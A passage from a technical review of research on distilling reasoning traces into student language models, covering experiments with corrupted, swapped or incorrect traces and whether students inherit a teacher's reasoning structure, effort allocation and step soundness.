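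The contrast with the mazes probably comes from how the problems get harder. Puduppully and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar maze has a different layout on a grid of the same size, while a longer word problem needs more calculations in sequence. When a problem needs more computation than a student can do silently, as in the multiplication experiments, the student has to write down intermediate results that belong to that problem. A maze may be easier in this respect because the answer is itself a long path, written one step at a time.

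The partly shuffled traces had unreadable openings, but they contained the right quantities for the problem and ended with a proper calculation. At 15 operations they gave 74.9 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for readable traces swapped in from another problem. For these calculations, being about the right problem mattered more than being fully intact, although completely shuffled traces did worse than swapped ones.

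### Correct and incorrect traces in question answering

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned pretrained student models on questions about short passages. They used rules to generate traces with two steps, naming the type of question and then quoting the facts needed to answer it.

In one example, the passage lists a man's jobs and their dates. The question is who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace gives the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the fact about the museum. For the incorrect traces, the researchers chose a wrong relation and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer.

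The main students were Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and one further test used Llama-3.1-8B. CoTemp QA contains questions about overlapping dates, like the one above, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple reasoning exercises.

| Questions | Student | Before training | Answers alone | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
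| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Models trained on incorrect traces did better than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in the other four. Qwen scored 11 points higher with incorrect traces on CoTemp QA, a gap too large to be chance, but its lead on bAbI was three questions.

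Training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five comparisons and practically tied with it in a sixth. Only Qwen on MARCO clearly gained from correct traces, and incorrect traces still produced about three-quarters of that gain. In the other comparisons, correct traces brought no real benefit for incorrect ones to match.

This is not surprising given what the traces contain. The student must compare the dates before it can write "during" and quote the fact about the museum, but the trace doesn't show that comparison, so it is closer to an early answer than to working. Students trained on correct traces named the right relation in only 47 per cent (Qwen) and 39 per cent (Llama) of the CoTemp questions. If they had learned to rely on the trace, a mistake there could make the answer wrong, while students trained on incorrect traces had no reason to rely on it.

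The incorrect traces were also more closely related to their problems than the swapped mazes were. They quoted the right passage and usually the right person, but the wrong fact. Students trained on them still quoted the right fact for 57 per cent (Qwen) and 74 per cent (Llama) of CoTemp questions, so they did not simply copy the errors in their training data.

### What the 28 per cent measures

Bhambri and colleagues write that correct traces "led to correct solutions only for 28% test-set problems". Taken literally, this is the share of all test problems on which the student wrote a correct trace followed by a correct answer. It differs from the success rate of correct traces, though the two are easily confused. If a student writes correct traces for 40 out of 100 problems and answers 28 of those 40 correctly, its correct traces have a success rate of 70 per cent.

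The success rate therefore depends on how many traces were correct, and the paper's figures support two different conclusions. Its stated method checks every step, so a trace must name the right relation to count as correct. Llama did so in only 39 per cent of CoTemp questions. If the 28 per cent refers to Llama, at least 70 per cent of its correct traces led to a correct answer. That would be a strong connection, since its overall accuracy was 39.6 per cent.

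But the paper also reports that Llama wrote correct traces before wrong answers on up to 51.8 per cent of CoTemp problems, which is impossible if a correct trace needs the right relation. Adding the 28 per cent gives 79.8, very close to the 79.4 per cent of problems on which Llama quoted the right fact. If quoting the right fact was enough to make a trace correct, only about 35 per cent of correct traces led to a correct answer, and we could infer almost nothing about the answer from a correct trace. We can't tell from the 28 per cent alone whether a correct trace needed the right relation or only the right fact.

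A statistical test in the paper found no reliable association between correct traces and correct answers. But the test covered only the students trained on incorrect traces, and one would expect no association in them.

### Traces that students learn from and readers dislike

The two-step traces are too short to represent the long traces that reasoning models write. Bhambri and colleagues chose them because a program can check them, and they limit their conclusions to question answering of this kind. But for CoTemp QA, they also trained students on real traces from DeepSeek-R1, on summaries of those traces, and on explanations of the traces written afterwards.

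DeepSeek-R1's full traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. The rule-built correct traces gave the lowest. The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the traces on a five-point scale, with 25 for each of the four types. The ratings reversed the order. On six statements about how clear and complete the reasoning was, DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 3.4 and the rule-built ones 4.8. Readers also rated DeepSeek-R1's traces as more demanding, at 4.65 against 2.31 for the rule-built ones.

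This is good evidence that a trace can be pleasant to read but poor training data. It is not evidence that student models benefit from meaningless text. The DeepSeek-R1 traces printed in the paper go through the jobs in the passage and compare their dates with the period in question. They are tedious to read, but they include the working that the rule-built traces leave out. The experiment did not include swapping these traces between questions, so it did not test whether their relation to the question mattered.

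### The case that meaning is unnecessary

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, turn these results into a general argument. They object to calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking" because the words suggest that it explains how the model reached the answer. In their view, students need a consistent pattern, whether or not people can make sense of it.

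They propose treating a trace as an addition to the prompt. Write T for the problem and A for the added text. The addition is useful if

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T).

This inequality can hold even if A is false, unreadable or not made of words. As further support, they cite a model that learned from A* traces with steps missing, DeepSeek's finding that accuracy fell when it trained its model to write more readable traces, and Li and colleagues' finding that students tolerate many errors in content. They allow that traces may have a meaning people can follow, but argue that this meaning may be accidental and that users should not base their trust on it.

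The inequality is correct, but it does not show why an addition helps. For a four-digit multiplication, the most useful addition is probably the set of partial products, which helps because those are the right numbers for that problem. So a trace can work through its meaning in a particular case even if meaning is unnecessary in general. The word problems with 15 operations look like such a case, since traces with the wrong quantities did not help.

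The maze results are also compatible with the view that structure matters. A swapped A* trace keeps its grammar and internal order, so A* still takes only cells that it added earlier off its list. Kambhampati and colleagues could reply that this is their point, because the student benefits from the form of a search unrelated to its maze. But the result is then evidence only that a trace need not relate to its problem. Testing whether the student needs a coherent search would require shuffling the lines within each trace.

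In all of these experiments, the student was still trained to produce the correct answer to each problem. This cannot by itself explain the result for the maze students trained from scratch, because training on answers alone gave only 10 per cent. It could explain the whole result from swapped traces with the pretrained Qwen student.

Much of this evidence also comes from one laboratory at Arizona State University, whose members wrote or co-wrote all four papers. To their credit, they published the baselines that weaken their own argument, but replications by other groups would help, especially with pretrained student models.

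### What each kind of damage preserves

These findings seem to conflict with the damage Li and colleagues caused by shuffling steps or replacing them with steps from other problems. Comparing what each experiment left intact resolves much of the conflict.

| Training text | Coherent within the trace | About the right problem | Correct final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long or medium traces with wrong answers | Mostly | Yes | No | Nearly as good as correct traces |
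| Long traces, all steps shuffled | No | Yes | Yes | Most of the gain lost |
| Long traces, all steps replaced | No | No | Yes | Worse than no distillation |
| Swapped A* traces, student from scratch | Yes | No | Yes | As good as correct traces, or better |
| Swapped A* traces, pretrained student | Yes | No | Yes | No better than answers alone |
| Swapped word-problem traces, student from scratch | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly worse than answers alone |
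| Incorrect two-step traces | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mixed |
| Questions shuffled against traces and answers | Yes | No | No | Very poor preparation for reinforcement learning |
| Whole long traces from other problems | Yes | No | Yes | Untested |

The first row has the most support. Yu and colleagues succeeded with wrong solutions that were coherent and about the right problem, which shows that a correct answer isn't necessary but leaves the other two properties untested. Puduppully and colleagues cite a similar result for examples in a prompt, where wrong steps kept most of the benefit as long as they were relevant and in a sensible order.

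Full replacement removes both a trace's coherence and its relation to the problem. It did more harm than full shuffling, which suggests that relation to the problem matters. But both kinds of trace were incoherent, and a student may respond differently to an unrelated trace that is coherent throughout.

No work published by late 2026 appears to have trained a pretrained student on problems paired with their correct answers but with complete, coherent traces from different problems, using long natural-language traces. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* comes closest. It shuffled the questions but kept each trace with its answer. Reinforcement learning then became "extremely ineffective", but the student had learned wrong answers as well as unrelated traces, and either could have been the cause.

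The results so far suggest that training on long, unrelated traces would do little harm on easy problems but a lot on hard ones, where the student has to write out its intermediate results. A fair test would report results for easy and hard problems separately. It would also include a student trained on the same answers without any trace, since that baseline changed how to interpret the results for the pretrained maze student, the word problems and the question answering.

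## Whether the student reasons as its teacher does

A student trained on intact traces may copy its teacher in some respects and not in others. Researchers have compared the two on three things:

- The mix of moves is how often a model calculates, infers, checks or tries something new, and which of these follows which.
- The allocation of effort is how much a model writes on one problem compared with another.
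- The soundness of steps is whether each step is true and follows from what it relies on.

A student can reproduce some aspects of its teacher's reasoning and lose others. Suppose it looks for the smallest multiple of 3 that is one less than a multiple of 5. It tries 4, rejects it "because 4 is even", then lists the multiples of 3 and arrives at 9. Its moves and answer match the teacher's, but the rejection is unsound because being even is irrelevant to the problem. If the student also wrote only six steps for a far harder version of the problem, it would be misallocating its effort.

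### The mix of moves

Chen and colleagues computed their transition table, described earlier, for DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and QwQ-32B, three strong reasoning models. When they used more than 2,000 traces per model, the tables of any two models had a correlation above 0.9. They conclude that effective long reasoning has a stable structure, which different models arrive at separately.

A correlation that high can still hide a large difference. In an invented example, one model's next move is normal operation 60 per cent of the time, deep reasoning 20 per cent, reflection 10 per cent and exploration 10 per cent, whatever its current move. A second model is the same except after reflection, where the figures are 50, 10, 10 and 30. The second model is three times as likely to explore after reflecting, yet the correlation between the two sets of transition probabilities is 0.95. Chen and colleagues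 report correlations of up to about 0.95 between DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, although Li, Xi and colleagues found that these two teachers differ noticeably in how often they propose a different approach.

The tables also depend on automatic labels from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which labelled every step. On 200 examples, its labels agreed well with human labels (the macro-F1 score, which weights each kind of move equally, was above 0.85). That is good enough for a rough table. But the same labeller was used for all three models, so any bias it has, such as labelling most short steps "normal operation", would make their tables look more alike.

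If separately trained models have such similar tables, a student that resembles its teacher may just resemble reasoning models in general. Testing this requires a model of similar ability that did not learn from that teacher. *Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) included one, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The paper compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B and with three of R1's students, of 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, on 748 mathematics questions at elementary, high school and college level.

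Matos and colleagues' tables use finer labels than Chen and colleagues' four moves. They had a language model generate labels, such as "problem decomposition" and "calculation", from 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's steps. A second language model then labelled every step from all five models, and a program counted how often each kind of step led to a different kind. They found that distillation could reproduce a similar style under some conditions, but the students diverged significantly from the teacher on simpler problems. Because the labels came from the teacher's traces, a kind of step found only in the students' traces would have had no label of its own, so the method may understate the differences.

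Students also seem to have trouble learning from two teachers at once. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 traces from either gpt-oss-120B or DeepSeek-R1. They also tried three combinations of 10,000 traces from each, with one teacher first, the other first, or both shuffled together. The student averaged 39.3 on six mathematics tests with gpt-oss-120B alone and 34.0 with DeepSeek-R1 alone. The combinations gave averages of 37.9, 31.9 and 31.6. Tables from different samples of the combined students' output correlated at no more than 0.8, so these students did not use a consistent mix of moves.

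Two combinations show the marked drop relative to either teacher alone that Chen and colleagues describe, but the best one beat DeepSeek-R1 alone by almost 4 points. The combined sets also contained only half as many traces from the better teacher. The paper does not include a student trained only on 10,000 gpt-oss-120B traces, which would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer of them. The evidence that mixing teachers makes a student's moves unstable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the student less accurate.

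Chen and colleagues compare a trace to a molecule, with deep reasoning as its covalent bonds, reflection as the hydrogen bonds that fold it back on itself, and exploration as the weak forces between distant parts. They support this partly with maps of the traces, which use a method called t-SNE to reduce the model's internal representation of each step from thousands of numbers to a point in three dimensions. On these maps, 81.7 per cent of reflections landed close to a group of earlier steps, which they interpret as folding.

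This is weak evidence. t-SNE keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the gaps between groups on the map mean little. Chen and colleagues also do not report how often other moves land near earlier steps, and in a long trace most steps might. They calculate "bond strengths" from the model's attention between steps. For deep reasoning, they measured attention to the step immediately before, and their proof that these bonds are strongest assumes that attention falls with distance. The order of the bond strengths may therefore reflect distance in the text more than the kind of move. The transition tables and accuracy scores do not depend on the map or the bond strengths, so they remain valid even if the analogy fails.

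### Loops in a student's reasoning

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) looked for structure in the student's internal activity rather than its words. In *Topology of Reasoning*, they treated each line of a trace as a step, averaged the model's internal activity over that line, and sorted all the steps into 200 groups by these averages. A trace then becomes a path from group to group, and it contains a cycle if it leaves a group and later returns, as it might when the model rechecks a sum.

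They compared a 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-32B, the model it started from. These are the shares of traces with at least one cycle, measured near the end of the network:

| Test | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13% | 61% |
| MATH-500 | 6% | 75% |
| AIME 2024 | 33% | 93% |

Distillation changed how the student moves through a problem. But Minegishi and colleagues did not measure DeepSeek-R1, so we don't know whether the student returns to earlier steps as often as its teacher does. Longer traces also have more chances to return to a group, and the comparison does not separate this effect of length from a change in reasoning.

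Their results for four students of different sizes show why more cycles need not mean better reasoning. The share of AIME traces with a cycle peaked at 100 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter student, compared with 93 per cent in the more accurate 32-billion-parameter student. The smaller student sometimes switched languages in the middle of a trace and repeated itself, which the method also counts as cycles.

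### The habits of a coding agent

A coding agent's recorded actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test, are easier to classify than sentences about mathematics. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, learned from the recorded work of another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

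The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two agents' distributions of actions, p and q:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v), summed over all actions v.

The actions include common sequences as well as single steps. The divergence is 0 if two agents match in how often they use each action, and 1 if they have no action in common. An agent that spends half its actions editing and half testing has a divergence of 0.31 from one that only edits.

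Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student were 0.25 apart. Models from the same family but different generations were 0.52 apart on average, and runs of the same model in two different software frameworks were 0.53 apart. The teacher and student also both ran a test straight after creating a file far more often than the other agents did.

This is the clearest evidence that a student can take on its teacher's way of working. It would be stronger with a measurement of Qwen2.5-32B, the student's base model, because some of the resemblance could predate distillation. Nearly all the Claude and GPT agents ran in the same framework as the student and its teacher, so the framework alone is unlikely to explain the resemblance.

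Resembling the teacher had little to do with success, however. The student's successful runs shared 20.4 per cent of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3 per cent. Oderinwale suggests that closer imitation might raise success rates, but a difference of about one percentage point gives that idea almost no support.

### Effort across problems

People take longer over harder problems, so human reaction times can help show whether a model spends more effort on harder problems too. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* measured effort by the number of tokens a model writes. The problems were arithmetic in digits and in words, syllogisms, checks of whether statements are consistent, questions about relations such as "taller than", and everyday judgements about causes. For each model, the researchers correlated the logarithm of its token count with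 the logarithm of human reaction time. They used instruction-tuned versions of the same Qwen and Llama models as proxies for the students before distillation.

| Models | Average correlation with human time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2 |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0 |
| Their six undistilled counterparts | 0.53 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.56 | 95.9 |

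The students matched human effort less well than both their teacher and their undistilled counterparts. The paper argues that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning and that imitation cannot pass it on. But the undistilled counterparts and DeepSeek-V3 matched human times nearly as well as DeepSeek-R1 did, so a model can evidently match them fairly well without being trained by reinforcement learning to write long traces.

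Human time shows only indirectly whether a student resembles its teacher. The researchers also compared the two directly, by checking whether they wrote unusually long traces on the same problems within each task. The average correlation with DeepSeek-R1 was 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for their undistilled counterparts, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). The students' overall spread of trace lengths came close to the teacher's, but there is no sign that training on its traces made them divide their effort among problems more like the teacher.

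The paper divides each model's average token count by its accuracy to get the tokens used per correct answer. The students' figures were about 2.44 times those of their counterparts. The paper concludes that a student lengthens its old answers by a fixed factor, whatever the difficulty.

This cannot be true of each individual problem. Multiplying every answer's length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, which leaves a correlation unchanged, so the students' answer lengths would still have correlated with human times at 0.53 instead of 0.34. The 2.44 comes from averages, so the students could have tripled the length of one answer and barely lengthened the next. The lengthening must have varied between problems, and a few runaway traces may be part of the reason. Matos and colleagues found that two of the students they tested sometimes fell into endless repetition.

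Length is also a weak proxy for structure. A 500-token trace could be one continuous derivation or five failed attempts, and the correlation can't distinguish them. The tasks are also easy enough that most of the students solved nearly all the arithmetic, so differences in length there may reflect wording more than difficulty. Students do adjust the length of their traces on a wider range of problems, as Li, Cao and colleagues' student did between MATH-500 and AIME.

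The students' average accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.0 per cent, with increases from 83.9 to 96.4 on syllogisms and from 78.7 to 87.2 on relational questions. The extra tokens may be wasteful on easy problems but still help on harder ones.

### The soundness of steps

A student model can choose the right answer to a medical question while getting the medicine wrong, so medical questions can be used to test its reasoning separately from its answers. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* did this with Qwen3-8B as the student and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. The teacher wrote two explanations for each of 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The explanations were ordinary worked solutions of up to 2,048 tokens, without the long search of a reasoning model.

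The student then answered 1,273 new questions. Its accuracy rose from 72.9 to 76.3 per cent with one answer per question, and from 74.7 to 84.1 per cent when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. To check the reasoning, they gave the language model Kimi-K2.6 one step at a time, along with the question and the correct answer. They told it to ignore tone and confidence and judge only whether the step contained a factual error. It flagged 30.6 per cent of the student's steps before distillation and 50.3 per cent after. It flagged 17.3 per cent of the steps in the teacher's explanations. On this measure, training on the teacher's text moved the student further from the teacher.

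The student's mix of reasoning steps changed much less. Steps that proposed, eliminated or revised a diagnosis made up 26.0 per cent of the total before distillation and 23.8 per cent after, although the explanations became somewhat shorter. Error rates rose in every kind of step, by 30.7 points for steps that proposed or compared diagnoses and by 15.6 to 20.4 points for the others.

A judge that knows the answer might mark a step as wrong just for considering another diagnosis, so the researchers repeated the audit on 500 questions without showing the judge, Kimi-K2.6, the answer. The error rate, averaged by question, still rose by 14.2 points, close to the 16.1 points in the main audit. But for steps that proposed diagnoses, the rise shrank to 8.0 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The overall decline in soundness is therefore well supported, but there isn't good support for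 an especially steep decline in steps that propose diagnoses.

Two other language models, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, also found more errors after distillation, though they gave no verdict on more than half the steps. Two clinicians independently labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and found that the error rate rose by 13.0 and 12.9 points. The exact error rates depend on the judge, and a step counts as wrong if any one of its claims is wrong, but every judge found an increase.

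The student's accuracy could rise despite this because a student can choose correctly among four options even when much of its explanation is wrong. The most common of the 64 answers changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the student's second choice, so distillation mostly changed the result where the vote was already close. Even on questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent.

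When the teacher kept getting a question wrong, the researchers showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that option. Only 4.3 per cent of the explanations were produced this way, but removing them from the training data cut the increase in errors by about a quarter. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that learning from traces written with the answer in view harmed a model.

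The researchers also tested other students, with 500 questions each and the same judge:

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Steps flagged before | Steps flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 | 74.4 | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5% | 49.1% |

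Mistral-7B, the weakest student, improved in both respects. The researchers suggest that it still had room to gain basic medical competence, whereas the others mainly learned to sound like experts without the knowledge to support each claim.

The effect is smaller outside medicine. A student trained on school word problems from GSM8K had errors in 11.3 per cent of its steps, up from 6.7, while its accuracy stayed at about 92 per cent. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the share of flagged steps fell from 9.2 to 8.6 per cent. A false step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so checking the answer reveals it, whereas a false remark about a disease that the student is ruling out often has no effect on the answer.

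### Whether copying the moves raises accuracy

All these comparisons observe students after training, so they can show that structure and accuracy rise or fall together but not that one causes the other. Chen and colleagues came closer to an experiment by giving students a teacher's mix of moves without any of the teacher's text. Their method, Mole-Syn, has an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, write new traces:

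1. The trace starts with exploration.
2. A program draws the next move at random, using the probabilities in the teacher's transition table.
3. The writer receives the question, the reasoning so far and an instruction to make that move.
4. The process repeats until the writer gives an answer.

The table below gives averages over six mathematics tests for students trained on 20,000 traces of each kind. "Plain" means that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the traces without a transition table.

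| Student | Before | Plain | QwQ's table | gpt-oss's table | QwQ's own traces | gpt-oss's own traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 2.7 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.3 | 27.8 | 32.3 | 32.4 | 35.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | 36.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 48.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 7 points from traces that followed QwQ's table, about two-thirds of what it gained from QwQ's own traces. The fairer comparison is with plain traces, because the same model wrote both. There the table was worth 4 to 8 points, depending on the student. (The 27.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is doubtful, since five of the six scores behind it also appear in the paper for a different student. The other two students show the same advantage.)

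The gains were on the easier tests. With either table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 35.2 to about 51 per cent on MATH-500. On AIME 2025 it stayed between 1 and 2 per cent, while QwQ's own traces raised it to 8.3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 12.5 to about 8 per cent on AIME 2024 with either table, while gpt-oss-120B's own traces raised it to 25.4. Knowing when to check and when to try something else apparently did not help students on problems where the writer had little of value to check or try.

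The ability of the model that wrote the traces mattered even more than the table. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weak model, wrote guided traces that followed a strong model's table and then trained on them, its average score fell from 25.3 to 14.0.

Part of the table's benefit may also come from length, since the repeated instructions keep the writer going, whereas an ordinary model tends to write a short solution. The paper does not include a control with the same number of instructions but a scrambled table, which would separate the effect of length from that of the table. It does vary the share of each move and reports that accuracy was best with a balanced mix. Too much exploration tended to keep the student from reaching a conclusion on hard problems. This is some evidence that the moves themselves matter, at least at the extremes.

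Within the normal range, though, the table is a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B have very similar tables, but Llama-3.1-8B-Base averaged 19.5 after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 33.7 after training on gpt-oss-120B's traces for the same questions. A four-move table does not capture what made gpt-oss-120B the better teacher for this student.

Keeping the teacher's structure therefore mostly accompanies accuracy but does not predict it. A student that never checks its work or changes its approach will probably do badly on hard problems, and teaching it to do both can help. Once it can, a closer resemblance to the teacher is only weak evidence that its answer will be right, and no evidence that its steps are true.
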